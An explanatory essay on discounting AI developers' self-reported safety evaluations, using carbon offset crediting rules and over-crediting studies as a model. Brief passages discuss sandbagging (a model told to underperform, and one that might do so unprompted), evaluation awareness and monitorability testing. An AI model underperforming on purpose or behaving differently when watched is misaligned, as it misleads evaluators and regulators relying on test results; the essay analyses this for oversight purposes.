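# How Regulators Should Discount AI Developers' Self-Reported Safety Evaluations

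## What developers report and what it means to discount it

Developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test each new model for dangerous abilities and check how strong its protections are. They publish the results or send them to a regulator, who may have to decide whether the model needs stronger protections or should stay unreleased. Most of these tests are self-reported evaluations, meaning that the developer designed the test, ran it on its own model and scored the answers. A regulator who cannot repeat them all has to decide how much weight to give the results.

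One answer is to discount self-reported results, which means adjusting them to be less favourable to whoever reported them. Carbon offset markets, in which companies pay for emission cuts elsewhere, have made such adjustments for about two decades. They have also issued many credits that their projects did not earn, so regulators can learn from their failures as well as their methods.

### A capability test and a safeguard test

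Most tests for dangerous capability follow four steps described in *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). Evaluators first work out how a model could cause harm. Second, they design proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins for the harmful activity. Third, they try to get the model to perform those tasks. Fourth, if it succeeds, they take some action, such as holding back the release. A threshold is the level of capability or risk that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt.

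OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, reports Astra's score on a test of the hands-on laboratory knowledge that a maker of biological weapons would need and could not easily look up. OpenAI and the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the test's 60 multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers. OpenAI set an indicative threshold of 80%, the score of a panel of experts when the most common expert answer to each question counts as the panel's. Astra answered 38 questions correctly (63.33%), well short of the threshold.

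But OpenAI had also trained Astra to refuse dangerous questions, and a refusal earns no marks. So the company reported a second score, which counts every refusal or evasive answer as correct. That score was 90%, or 54 out of 60. The verdict therefore depends on how to count the 16 questions that the model did not properly answer. Excluding them gives 38 out of 44, or 86%. Assuming that Astra would have guessed at random on them gives about 70%. OpenAI used the 90% figure. Three of its four tests of this kind came out above their thresholds, and it treated Astra as having "High" biological capability, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

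A safeguard test instead measures whether a user who asks for harmful help gets it. OpenAI put severe biological requests to Astra and rated 99.8% of the responses safe, up from 94.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, ran its own test and found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, so about one in six got past the refusals.

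The two results do not contradict each other, because the requests differed and OpenAI gave credit for any safe response, while SecureBio counted only blocks and refusals. When SecureBio tested the earlier model, it noted that the answers a model does give vary in how risky they are. Nobody can tell from these numbers how much of the gap comes from the different requests and how much from a lenient standard. That would take a paired test, in which the developer and an outsider each evaluate the same model on the same requests.

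Regulators need to judge capability and safeguards separately because a developer can change one without changing the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two configurations, one with extra safeguards for general use.

### How the results reach outsiders

Developers report safety evaluations mainly in system cards, the long documents they publish with their models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers safeguards, honesty, sabotage and dangerous capabilities, among other topics. Risk reports use test results to argue for a conclusion about overall danger, and system cards often contain such conclusions too. In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks from releasing the model "remain low given our current mitigations". A regulator can adjust a score of 63% by some number of points,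 but it is much less clear what it would mean to adjust a judgment of "low".

Developers also file documents with governments, such as the Model Report under the EU's Code of Practice and the disclosures that California's SB 53 requires. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the Californian approach as one in which developers disclose the evidence behind their practices and government bodies have the power to verify it.

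Many readers will see only a summary. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) condenses the Astra card into seven points, and the biology results are not among them.

### Which way the reporter would like the figure to lean

A developer gains from a low score on dangerous capability, since a high one can bring costly safeguards or a delay. It gains from a high score on safeguards, just as the owner of a carbon project, who sells credits, gains from a high figure for emissions avoided. Discounting a capability score means adding to it, although the word suggests subtraction.

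| Reported figure | Reporter | Figure the reporter would prefer | Effect of a discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Developer | Low | Raises it |
| Strength of safeguards | Developer | High | Lowers it |
| Emissions avoided | Project owner | High | Lowers it |

These incentives are tendencies, and they are weaker for developers than the table suggests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 4.5*, his review of that model's card, that tests of dangerous capability are often credible signs of general capability, which customers pay for. Safeguards also have a commercial cost. A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score and be useless, so OpenAI also measures how often Astra answers harmless biology questions. That figure fell from 0.989 to 0.978 as the safety score rose. A project owner has no comparable reason to want a smaller number.

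### Random error, bias and missing evidence

A reported figure can mislead in three ways: through random sampling error, bias or missing components. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *Working Group II* report lists all three among the problems that data can have.

Random error falls on both sides of the truth and shrinks as measurements accumulate. Sixty questions are a small sample of everything an evaluator could ask about laboratory work, and another sixty would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error of a proportion is usually calculated as √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of p = 0.633 on n = 60 questions, it is about 6 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 12 points either way. Ten times as many questions would narrow that range to about 4 points either way.

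Bias pushes results in one direction, and a larger sample does not reduce it. Astra's refusals are a bias because each one lowers the raw score, and they would lower it just as much in a test of 600 questions. Allowing for random error does not correct for bias, and a regulator who did only that would have put Astra's score at 76% at most, still under the 80% threshold. Repeating the test does not reveal the bias either. ISRIC, a soil research institute, makes the same point about field measurements for greenhouse gas models, where repeated measurement captures only the random part of the error.

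Testing can fail to draw out everything a model can do, a problem called under-elicitation. Its causes include refusals, weak prompts, missing software tools and a lack of extra training on the task. OpenAI therefore calls its capability results a lower bound. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is another cause because it may change how the model behaves.

Bias can also make a developer's model look more dangerous than it is. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because some of the flaws were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and broke in using a different one it recalled.

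When a developer leaves out evidence, regulators have no figure to correct. OpenAI's public account of Astra's safeguards summarises an internal report, and the company withholds details that could help attackers. The reason is sound, but outsiders still cannot judge what the details would show. Mowshowitz complains that Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro mentions tests without giving the results, and that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 does the same in places. The gaps are wider among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. It found some form of model card for 498 of them but safety-specific fields for only 376, and the safety sections often warned of harmful output without describing a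 test or an observed failure.

Each kind of error may need its own remedy. Asking more questions reduces random error. Bias can be corrected if its direction is known and someone can estimate its size; otherwise, a better test is needed. When evidence is missing, a regulator can demand it or assume that it is unfavourable.

### Five responses to a self-report

The easiest response is to accept the figure. This is reasonable when the developer has reported against its own interest, as OpenAI did when it announced that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of cybersecurity capability in its framework.

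A regulator can instead reduce the figure by a formula, such as counting every refusal as a correct answer. Carbon markets multiply claimed reductions by a conservativeness factor, a number below one, because the claims are uncertain. A regulator can also use a safety margin, a gap between the estimated risk and the highest acceptable risk that leaves room for error in the estimate. Formulas are quick and treat every developer alike, but they require a rough estimate of the error, and for bias that estimate has to come from outside the test.

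A cautious default avoids the need for an estimate. OpenAI treated Astra as "High" in biology as a precaution, while noting that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. The rule sensibly puts the burden on the developer, which has both the means and the motive to produce better evidence. Barnett and Thiergart would go much further. They argue that a "safe" result assumes that evaluators have thought of every route to harm, that a model which fails the proxy task would also fail the real one, and that elicitation was adequate. They propose that developers publish and justify these assumptions for review by outside experts, and that development stop where the justification is inadequate. They also think many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified well, so their default would often stop development.

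To check a result, an outsider examines the developer's methods and records. This can catch plain mistakes, such as the misconfigured test that led OpenAI to revise Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after release. Checking is less likely to catch a badly chosen test, because the checker starts from the test the developer chose.

Outsiders can rerun a developer's test to get their own measurement, but this requires time and access. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute says that light automated testing takes one to two weeks, including quality checks, and its most intensive testing takes several weeks. Evaluators often have too little time. When the institute examined how easily overseers could monitor Astra, it could not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent. Access is also limited. *Evaluating AI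 Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that OpenAI's framework makes no firm commitment to have outsiders replicate its evaluations, only to work with them if the company deems it necessary. Developers may be moving faster in practice than in their written commitments. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid questions about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

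Even a perfect rerun of a developer's evaluation does not remove any bias that both testers share. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A model that underperformed without being told to could get the same low score in the developer's test and the outsider's, and the matching results would look like confirmation. The AI Security Institute considers the science too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

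### How a carbon credit is made

A carbon credit normally stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that a project has kept out of the atmosphere. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the UN offset scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, shows how a claim becomes a credit.

The project owner first writes a design document that sets out the baseline, meaning the emissions assumed to occur without the project, and a method for monitoring what happens with it. A verifier, an accredited private firm that the project owner usually pays, then assesses the design. According to the UNFCCC's *CDM Project Cycle*, a guide from the UN climate secretariat, the scheme's Executive Board must register the project before it can earn credits. The UNFCCC's *CDM Project Activity Cycle* puts the design assessment at nine months to two years, sometimes longer. Voluntary schemes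 outside the UN system can be less demanding, and the Offset Guide notes that some do not require this early check.

Once the project is running, the owner monitors emissions and reports the reduction. A verifier confirms the reduction and, according to the UNFCCC, submits a report to the Board with a request to issue the credits. People in the field call this MRV, for measurement, reporting and verification.

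Suppose a landfill owner captures methane. The baseline is 100,000 tonnes a year, the meters show 40,000 tonnes still escaping, and the owner claims 60,000 credits. If the landfill would have emitted only 80,000 tonnes without the project, the true saving is 40,000 tonnes, and 20,000 of the credits correspond to no reduction in emissions. This is over-crediting, and better meters would not prevent it because the error is in the baseline.

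AI evaluation has the same weak point. To judge how dangerous a model is, an evaluator has to compare what people can do with it to what they could do without it. This is why the AI Security Institute runs studies that compare AI help with existing tools such as internet search. In both fields, an interested party produces a figure that depends partly on a situation nobody observed, and an authority acts on it. Carbon regulators have tried to address this problem with formulas, defaults and paid checkers, and researchers have since studied how well these worked.

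The best-known version of the comparison is about compute, the processing power used to train a model, rather than safety evaluations. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article from February 2026, Christoph proposes tradable permits for compute. The scheme is based on the EU's emissions market, where regulators cap emissions that they can measure at the smokestack. Christoph concedes that the analogy has limits. Compute is not itself harm, carbon markets took years to calibrate and suffered from surplus permits and questionable offsets, and developers might split up their training runs to stay under the limits. Regulators would also have to define which runs count as high-stakes and keep the monitoring from becoming surveillance of private innovation.

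Compute appeals to Christoph because it can be metered, whereas judging a model's capabilities is subjective. Safety evaluations enter the proposal only through a multiplier that raises or lowers the number of permits a developer needs, and Christoph assumes that the results will come from independent evaluators, a check that regulators often lack. The offset market is a closer parallel for a regulator that has only the developer's own figures, because baselines in that market are unobservable and those reporting are self-interested.

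## How UN carbon offset rules cut credit for uncertain measurements

In April 2008 the Methodologies Panel, a group of experts advising the CDM's Executive Board, proposed a formula in its *Thirty-second meeting Report Annex 14* for deciding how many credits an uncertain claim should earn.

The panel started from the uncertainty range around a project's claimed reduction, at 95% confidence. For example, a claim of 100,000 tonnes at ±15% means the true figure probably lies between 85,000 and 115,000. If the range was ±15% or narrower, the owner would receive credit for the whole claim. If it was wider, the owner would multiply the claim by a conservativeness factor that falls as the range widens.

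| Uncertainty of the claimed reduction | Conservativeness factor | Credits on a claim of 100,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to ±15% | None | 100,000 |
| Above ±15%, up to ±30% | 0.943 | 94,300 |
| Above ±30%, up to ±50% | 0.893 | 89,300 |
| Above ±50%, up to ±100% | 0.836 | 83,600 |
| Above ±100% | Left to the methodology | Varies |

A methodology is the approved rulebook for one type of project, which sets out how to calculate the baseline and monitor emissions.

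An owner who claims 100,000 tonnes at ±40% would receive 89,300 credits. If the owner measured to within ±15% and the estimate stayed the same, they would receive all 100,000, or 10,700 more. That extra precision can be expensive. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so moving from ±40% to ±15% takes about seven times as many measurements. Moving from ±40% to ±30% takes less than twice as many and earns back 5,000 credits.

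Because the factor changes in steps, narrowing the range from ±50% to ±31% earns no extra credits, but narrowing it to ±30% earns 5,000. An owner near a boundary therefore has a reason to understate the uncertainty. The panel would have let owners calculate the uncertainty themselves if the methodology could not supply a figure, or if they thought they could achieve a lower one.

The limit applies to the emission reduction as a whole, which is the difference between two uncertain numbers. The landfill in the earlier example has a baseline of 100,000 tonnes, of which 40,000 still escape. If each number is uncertain by ±10% and the errors are independent, the uncertainty in the difference is ±√(10,000² + 4,000²), or about ±10,800 tonnes. That is ±18% of the 60,000 tonnes claimed, so the project would lose credits even though both inputs are within ±15%.

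### Why deduct anything if errors cancel?

The panel wanted to give owners a reason to measure better without forcing them to. An owner could install more accurate meters, take a larger sample, or accept the discount if improvements cost too much. The panel also wanted to stop owners who had their own data from using a default value just to get more credits.

It described the 15% limit as "quite lenient" for a single project, but justified it partly on the grounds that random errors cancel across the scheme, since some projects claim too much and others too little. If 100 projects of equal size each have an independent error of ±40%, their combined total, which is what matters for the climate, is uncertain by only ±4%.

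This argument also weakens the case for any deduction. If projects' estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, a factor of 0.893 under-credits the projects by 10.7% on average, even though the errors mostly cancel out in the total. In that case, the deduction makes sense mainly as an incentive.

Errors cancel only if they are independent, and projects often share their inputs. If a hundred projects use the same default value and it is too high, they all claim too much. Owners can also turn random error into bias by choosing whichever permitted method gives the higher number, which is the behaviour the panel was trying to prevent. Errors also cancel only over many cases, so an AI regulator who judges a handful of frontier models a year cannot rely on this, especially if one serious misjudgment could do great harm.

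### What the Board decided

The CDM Executive Board's *Proposed Agenda and Annotations* (2008) listed the guidance for approval in May 2008, but the Board did not adopt it. According to its *Thirty-ninth meeting Report* (2008), the Board asked the panel to keep working on the proposal. The Board wanted a procedure for assessing the uncertainty of each input and a limit on acceptable uncertainty. It also asked how letting owners choose their level of uncertainty would affect how often monitoring is required.

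The request for a maximum points to a real weakness in the table. A project with an uncertainty of ±100% would still earn 83.6% of its credits, even though its actual reductions could be anywhere from zero to twice the claim.

The work then lost priority, according to *Review of monitoring uncertainty requirements in the CDM* (Shishlov and Bellassen, 2014). Governments meeting in Durban in 2011 asked the Board to return to the subject, and a new draft standard appeared in May 2013. It was still a draft when the review was written in October 2014. Meanwhile, some methodologies, including those for forestry and wastewater treatment, had their own discounts.

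### The factors for national inventories

The panel's factors closely resemble ones that governments had already agreed on for another purpose. Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries with emission limits report national greenhouse gas inventories, and teams of outside experts review them. The UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2006) lets a team replace a country's figure only if the data are incomplete or the country has departed from the IPCC's methods. The team then makes its own estimate, preferably with a simple default method, and multiplies it by a conservativeness factor.

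The factor always shifts the estimate against the country. A country benefits from a high emissions figure for the base year, which determines how much it may emit later, and from a low figure for the years in which its limit applies. The factor is therefore below one for base-year emissions and above one for later emissions. If the adjusted figure would still favor the country more than the figure it reported, the team keeps the reported figure.

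Before any of this happens, the country has six weeks to respond to the team's concerns and can supply a better estimate. The factor never applies to a country that reports properly, however uncertain its emissions are. The CDM panel would have applied its discount to competent measurements too.

A November 2014 UNFCCC technical paper on the Kyoto Protocol's accounting rules explains how to derive the inventory factors and proposes updating them using the original approach. The secretariat sorts uncertainties into five bands and assigns one representative value to each. It then assumes that the possible true values follow a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with no values below zero. The 25th percentile of that distribution gives the factor below one, and the 75th gives the factor above one.

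| Uncertainty | Representative value | Factor for base-year emissions | Factor for later emissions | CDM panel's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 7% | 0.98 | 1.02 | None |
| Above 10%, up to 30% | 20% | 0.94 | 1.06 | 0.943, from 15% |
| Above 30%, up to 50% | 40% | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.893 |
| Above 50%, up to 100% | 75% | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.836 |
| Above 100% | 150% | 0.73 | 1.37 | Left to the methodology |

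A formula reproduces the inventory factors. For a representative uncertainty u, the lower factor is (1 + u) raised to the power −0.344, and the higher factor is its reciprocal. The 0.344 is 0.674 divided by 1.96, which are the respective distances from the median to the 25th percentile and to the edge of the 95% range, measured in standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. With u = 0.4, the lower factor is 0.89. The CDM panel described its table only as an adaptation of IPCC tables and did not show how it calculated its factors, but they are close enough to the inventory factors to suggest a similar method.

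Regulators have to choose what chance of over-crediting to accept before they can use statistics to calculate a discount factor. Using the 25th percentile means accepting a one-in-four chance that a project gets too many credits, if the error is random and the stated range is correct. Reducing that chance to 5% would, on the same assumptions, require a factor of about 0.75, and the claim of 100,000 tonnes at ±40% would earn about 75,000 credits instead of 89,300.

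### Bias, which the table does not cover

The panel's table accounts only for random error. In the landfill example, the baseline was too high, so the owner claimed 60,000 tonnes when the true saving was 40,000. At ±18% uncertainty, the table would reduce the claim to 56,580 credits, 16,580 of which would represent no reduction in emissions. If the owner bought better meters and brought the uncertainty below ±15%, the project would get all 60,000 credits, and the over-crediting would rise to 20,000.

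The panel left bias to be handled in the individual methodologies, requiring cautious assumptions in each methodology wherever bias could not be eliminated. One way is to leave some emissions out of the baseline, such as those from extracting and transporting fossil fuels. Another is to apply a fixed correction, as in a methodology for waste projects that multiplied the modelled baseline emissions from landfill by 0.9.

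Applied to the example, that correction would lower the baseline from 100,000 tonnes to 90,000 and the claim from 60,000 to 50,000, removing half of the excess. The 10% cut to the baseline removes a sixth of the credits because every tonne taken off the baseline also comes off the claim. But 0.9 is the right factor only if the model overstates emissions by about a ninth, and someone has to establish that from evidence other than the project's own report. Researchers who later looked for such evidence found that many credits had no real reduction behind them.

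Bias can also enter through monitoring, for instance if a meter reads consistently high. Such errors do not cancel out over many readings. The CDM's experts had worked out factors to three decimal places for errors that largely do, but the panel said it had no information on how project owners dealt with monitoring bias or how verifiers checked it. It suggested that the Board might give verifiers more guidance.

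### What better monitoring costs

Shishlov and Bellassen put the total cost of monitoring, reporting and verification (MRV) at a few cents a tonne for some large industrial gas projects and €1.20 or more for small, scattered ones. Most estimates of the cost of periodic monitoring fall between €3,000 and €18,000. For public transport projects it could reach €144,000, because owners had to survey passengers repeatedly. Measuring how full the vehicles were could cost €18,000 per monitoring period, although occupancy reportedly changed little over time.

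Each further gain in precision tends to cost more than the last. In one model of soil carbon, cutting the sampling error from 10% to 5% multiplies the cost of monitoring by four or five. This roughly matches the square-root rule, under which halving the error takes four times as many samples.

More precise measurement pays for itself more easily on large projects. Suppose the owner in the first example could reduce the measurement uncertainty from ±40% to ±15% by spending another €15,000. The 10,700 extra credits would cover the cost at any price above about €1.40 each. A project a tenth of the size would gain only 1,070 credits from the same spending and would need a price of about €14 each.

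Few owners had to make that calculation, because the rules seldom rewarded precision. Shishlov and Bellassen examined the ten most used CDM methodologies, which covered more than 80% of registered projects, and counted how many key variables in each had a discount for uncertainty. Their counts, which they call a coarse approximation, total about 3 of 41 variables. The methodologies for waste energy and coal mine methane had none. Owners who used sample surveys had to reach a set precision, normally ±10%, and gained nothing by exceeding it.

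Some rules were so strict that they kept projects out. An early methodology for distributing efficient light bulbs required owners to sample four groups of at least 100 households each and to meter the use of individual lamps. Two years after its approval, nobody had registered a project under it. The Project Developer Forum's letter to the Board, *Call for input on "Issues included in the annotated agenda"* (2013), lists a total of one registered project.

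In 2008 the Board approved an alternative that let owners assume 3.5 hours of use a day instead of measuring it. By one estimate, this and other cautious assumptions reduced a project's credits by about 30%, but 36 of the 42 registered lighting projects had used the alternative by March 2013. Most owners of projects that distribute efficient cookstoves also chose a simpler method, a test that involves boiling water under standard conditions, even though measuring fuel use in real kitchens may produce better data and more credits.

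A cautious default can therefore keep a scheme usable when measurement is expensive. It is less effective at getting better evidence, because many owners will accept a large deduction to avoid measuring.

The draft standard of May 2013 would have cut credit for imprecise measurements much more sharply. If the calculated measurement uncertainty exceeded 5%, the standard would have reduced the claim by that entire percentage. Read literally, a claim of 100,000 tonnes at ±40% would earn 60,000 credits. Improving the measurement to ±5% would therefore gain 40,000 credits, compared with the 10,700 available in 2008 for reaching ±15%.

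The Project Developer Forum, which represents companies that develop offset projects, welcomed the idea of a standard but wanted a different kind of deduction, in which every methodology would produce a best estimate and then apply one openly stated conservativeness factor. It objected that cautious assumptions compound. Three assumptions that each take off 10% together take off 27%, and the final figure doesn't show this. Shishlov and Bellassen cite an extreme case, a study of cookstoves in which using the cautious end of the range for two unmeasured inputs left projects with no credits.

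The Forum's members would profit from smaller deductions, but the argument for a single visible factor does not depend on their motives, because outsiders can dispute a factor they can see. The Forum also proposed that the UN count the withheld credits each year and set them against any it had issued because of verifiers' failures. That would make public how many credits were withheld for uncertainty, but it would also use a margin meant for uncertainty to cover verifiers' mistakes, and could leave too little for either.

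### A baseline that falls every year

The Paris Agreement's own crediting scheme, the Article 6.4 mechanism, lowers the baseline itself. The UNFCCC's *Application of the requirements of Chapter V.B (Methodologies)*, in force since October 2024, requires baselines to be below business-as-usual emissions, those that would plausibly occur without the project. It also calls for adjusting baselines downward to keep them consistent with the agreement's temperature goal, while considering whether important technologies remain economically viable.

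The details are in a separate baseline standard. Hession, of the mechanism's Supervisory Body, says in the Manila Bulletin's *Justification sought on UN body's emissions baseline adjustment* (2025) that the body adopted the standard that year, and calls the new rules "quite radical and different". The UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, an expert panel's draft, explains how the adjustment works.

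An owner can derive a baseline from the best available technology, from the average of the best-performing comparable activities, or from existing or historical emissions. Under the draft, only a baseline derived from existing or historical emissions starts with a cut. The cut grows with the baseline's uncertainty, because a less certain baseline must be lowered further before anyone can be confident that it is below business as usual. The draft also sets a minimum cut, which takes account of how much the project reduces emissions.

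After that, the adjustment grows for all three kinds of baseline. The annual increase must be at least 1% of baseline emissions in the year the project starts earning credits. At the minimum rate, the calculation is:

Adjusted baseline after t years = Bₜ − (D + 0.01 × B₀ × t)

Here Bₜ is the unadjusted baseline for that year, B₀ is the baseline in the starting year, and D is the initial cut, if there is one. The owner also makes a cautious estimate of business as usual and must use the lower of the two baselines.

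One per cent of the baseline can be a small or a very large share of a project's credits. The projects below all have a constant baseline of 100,000 tonnes and no initial cut, so their adjusted baseline after nine years is 91,000 tonnes.

| Project's own emissions | Credits in the starting year | Credits after nine years | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 91,000 | 9% |
| 40,000 | 60,000 | 51,000 | 15% |
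| 90,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 90% |

A project that makes a modest improvement to a large source of emissions could soon earn no credits. The draft therefore allows exemptions from the annual increase if the Supervisory Body approves. One possible ground is economic viability, for example when the adjustment would leave a project with no creditable reductions, but other grounds are possible. Those who write methodologies can also propose a different way to calculate the initial cut, and host countries may impose stricter adjustments.

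Unlike the 2008 table, this device applies to the baseline, where over-crediting often starts. But it can be slow to correct a badly inflated one. In the landfill example, the baseline was 100,000 tonnes and should have been 80,000. With no initial cut, the minimum annual increase would take 20 years to close that gap. The comparison with business as usual could catch the problem at once, but only if the business-as-usual estimate is sound, and the project's own participants calculate that estimate under the methodology's rules.

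Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, thought the adjustment too small for a different reason. In its comments on the draft standard, *CMW inputs to SBM on the Baseline standard* (2025), the group argued that the proposed size "appears too low" to meet the stated objective and that the rules did not adequately address alignment with the Paris temperature goal. It asked for a quantitative and enforceable way to demonstrate that alignment.

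The arithmetic supports the group on the minimum rate, since a baseline that falls each year by 1% of its starting value takes a century to reach zero. The standard's defenders can reply that methodologies may set a faster decline and that a steeper fall would exclude useful projects. How well the rules serve the temperature goal will depend on how many methodologies exceed the minimum and how freely the Supervisory Body grants exemptions. The text is still changing, and a second version of *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies* is in draft.

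Gold Standard, a private body that certifies carbon credits, calculates the size of the cut from the goal the cut is meant to serve. Its *Downward Adjustment Factor (DAF) Determination* links the adjustment to the host country's long-term climate targets and supplies default values for 2026 to 2030.

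## Forest and cookstove credits that overstated their effect

Researchers have since checked many carbon projects against outside evidence and found errors much larger than the CDM panel's deductions allowed for, usually in the owners' favour. In forest projects, most of the error came from the baseline.

### How the choice of baseline inflates forest credits

Avoided-deforestation projects, known as REDD+, earn credits for protecting trees that people would otherwise have cut down. Verra, a private American body that certifies carbon credits, published its first rules for them in 2010. Verra's *REDD has never been easy*, a 2025 article for the COP30 climate summit, explains how the original method worked.

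The owner picked a reference region, an area near the project that resembled it but was losing forest. The owner measured deforestation there, usually over the previous ten years, and assumed that without the project, the project's forest would disappear at a similar rate. To get the baseline emissions, the owner multiplied the hectares the forest would lose by the carbon stored in each hectare. The project earned credits for the difference between that baseline and the emissions from any forest it lost.

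Suppose a project protects 100,000 hectares of forest, each storing the equivalent of 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and loses 400 hectares a year. The owner can justify using either of two reference regions.

| Deforestation in the reference region | Baseline loss per year | Loss avoided on paper | Credits per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 500 hectares | 100 hectares | 40,000 |
| 2% a year | 2,000 hectares | 1,600 hectares | 640,000 |

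The second region loses forest four times as fast as the first but yields 16 times as many credits, because the project's actual loss is the same in both cases. The owner has falsified nothing, and a satellite check of the project would confirm the 400 hectares for either choice of region.

Verra concedes that the old rules left "room for discretionary decisions" about the reference region, but maintains that the method was credible given the data and tools of the time. *The ICVCM endorsement of project REDD*, by the carbon credit rating firm Calyx Global, says that projects "gerrymander" their reference areas despite the guidelines. In an article for CIFOR, a forestry research centre, forest researcher Sven Wunder compares the baselines to a rubber band. He adds that many owners chose forest far from roads, markets and people, where few trees were at risk to begin with. Similar unprotected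 forest usually did about as well.

An inflated baseline is not necessarily dishonest. A project owner may have extrapolated from a decade of heavy deforestation that turned out to be unusual, and since baselines usually stayed fixed for ten years, nobody had to correct the forecast when conditions changed. Outsiders who see only the claim cannot tell an honest mistake from deliberate inflation, but the number of excess credits is the same either way.

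### Comparing projects with matched forest

*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) examined 27 Verra-certified projects in Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia. The study measured forest loss over the same years on similar land without a project, rather than forecasting deforestation.

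For each project, the researchers placed 1,000 circles at random across the country, each the size of the project. They kept those under similar deforestation pressure, measured by the rate of forest loss in a 10-kilometre band around each site before the project began. They then weighted these circles so that their average, called a synthetic control, matched the project's earlier deforestation and physical features, such as slope and distance to towns, as closely as possible. If the project and its control lost forest at the same rate beforehand and the project lost less afterwards, the researchers credited the project with the difference.

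The team tested the method in two ways. It built controls from the first half of the pre-project years and checked whether they predicted the second half. It also treated the control circles as if they were projects. Any effect found there had to be noise, so the team counted a real project's effect only if it could be distinguished from that noise. After dropping poor matches, the team had 26 sites to analyse.

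In the version published in *Science*, eight of the 26 sites showed some evidence of reduced deforestation. The projects had expected to generate 89 million credits. Wunder writes for CIFOR that about 5.4 million of these (6.1%) probably represented additional reductions. According to Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023), 68% of the credits came from projects that had not significantly reduced deforestation. The rest came from projects that had reduced it, but by less than they claimed.

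The 6.1% may be somewhat too low. West and colleagues counted any project without a statistically significant effect as saving nothing, even if it had real savings too small for the test to detect.

### Verra's objections and later studies

In Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023), unnamed reviewers call the study's conclusions "patently unreliable". They point out that the study covered about a quarter of Verra's registered projects, and that each synthetic control consisted of only one to nine circles of land, which could be hundreds of kilometres from the project. The study compared projects in Colombia's Pacific region with land in the Amazon and the Andes, and matched sites on physical features but not on forest type or farming practices.

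The reviewers also argue that the method selects control areas under little threat. Verra requires a project area to be fully forested at the start, so its past deforestation is close to zero, and control areas with a similar history may be in no danger. Owners say they choose forest that is about to come under pressure. If a new road is planned, past deforestation will not reflect the threat, and a comparison based on it could miss a real saving.

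Another objection is that synthetic controls involve many choices, so a researcher could pick the ones that give a convenient answer. The same is true of the owners' baselines, and owners, unlike researchers, earn more credits by choosing a convenient one. The reviewers also criticise the satellite data, which record tree cover rather than deforestation and are not consistent between the periods before and after 2011. West's team had already pointed out that it used the same data for projects and controls, so errors should affect both. This does not fully answer the objection, because the team also compared its results with baselines that owners had drawn from other data.

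Checking whether other researchers get similar results is a better way to settle the dispute. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) compares West's studies, including an earlier one of Brazil, with a study by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues that matched small patches of land instead of whole project areas. Across all the projects each group could assess, West's studies imply that 8.2% of credits were real and Guizar-Coutiño's implies 42%. Much of that gap comes from the choice of projects, since the figures are 10.5% and 18.5% for the 26 projects that both groups assessed.

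The newest large test is slightly more favourable to the projects. In *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used synthetic controls on 52 projects in 12 countries. They found evidence to support 13.2% of tradable credits, and 19% of projects met their reported targets. iDiv, a German biodiversity institute where one of the researchers works, reports that about a third of the 66 project units had significantly less deforestation than their controls, while a sixth had more. Most Colombian projects had claimed a deforestation risk more than ten times the team's estimate.

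These studies all found that most of the credits were not real, so the finding is unlikely to be a quirk of West's controls. But for the 26 individual projects covered by both sets of studies, the correlation between the two estimates was only 0.4, so a project that does well in one may do badly in the other.

### Baselines that owners do not set

Verra began merging its forest rules in 2020 and released the new version, VM0048, in November 2023. Project owners no longer choose a reference region. According to Verra, expert organisations measure deforestation across a whole country or state over ten years, and Verra assumes that the average rate will continue for the next six. Modellers map where losses are most likely, and Verra gives each project a share of the expected total in proportion to the risk at its location.

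Calyx Global compares the total to a pie. A project in a threatened area gets a bigger slice, but project owners cannot enlarge the pie. Verra also makes a deduction for statistical uncertainty before dividing the total among projects. This kind of deduction suits its purpose better here because owners no longer choose the number it applies to.

Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026) estimates that 15 established Brazilian projects would receive about 40% fewer credits on average than under their old baselines. Almost half could lose 50% or more, some could lose at least 90%, and a few could gain. A flat 40% cut would have given many of them far too many or too few credits.

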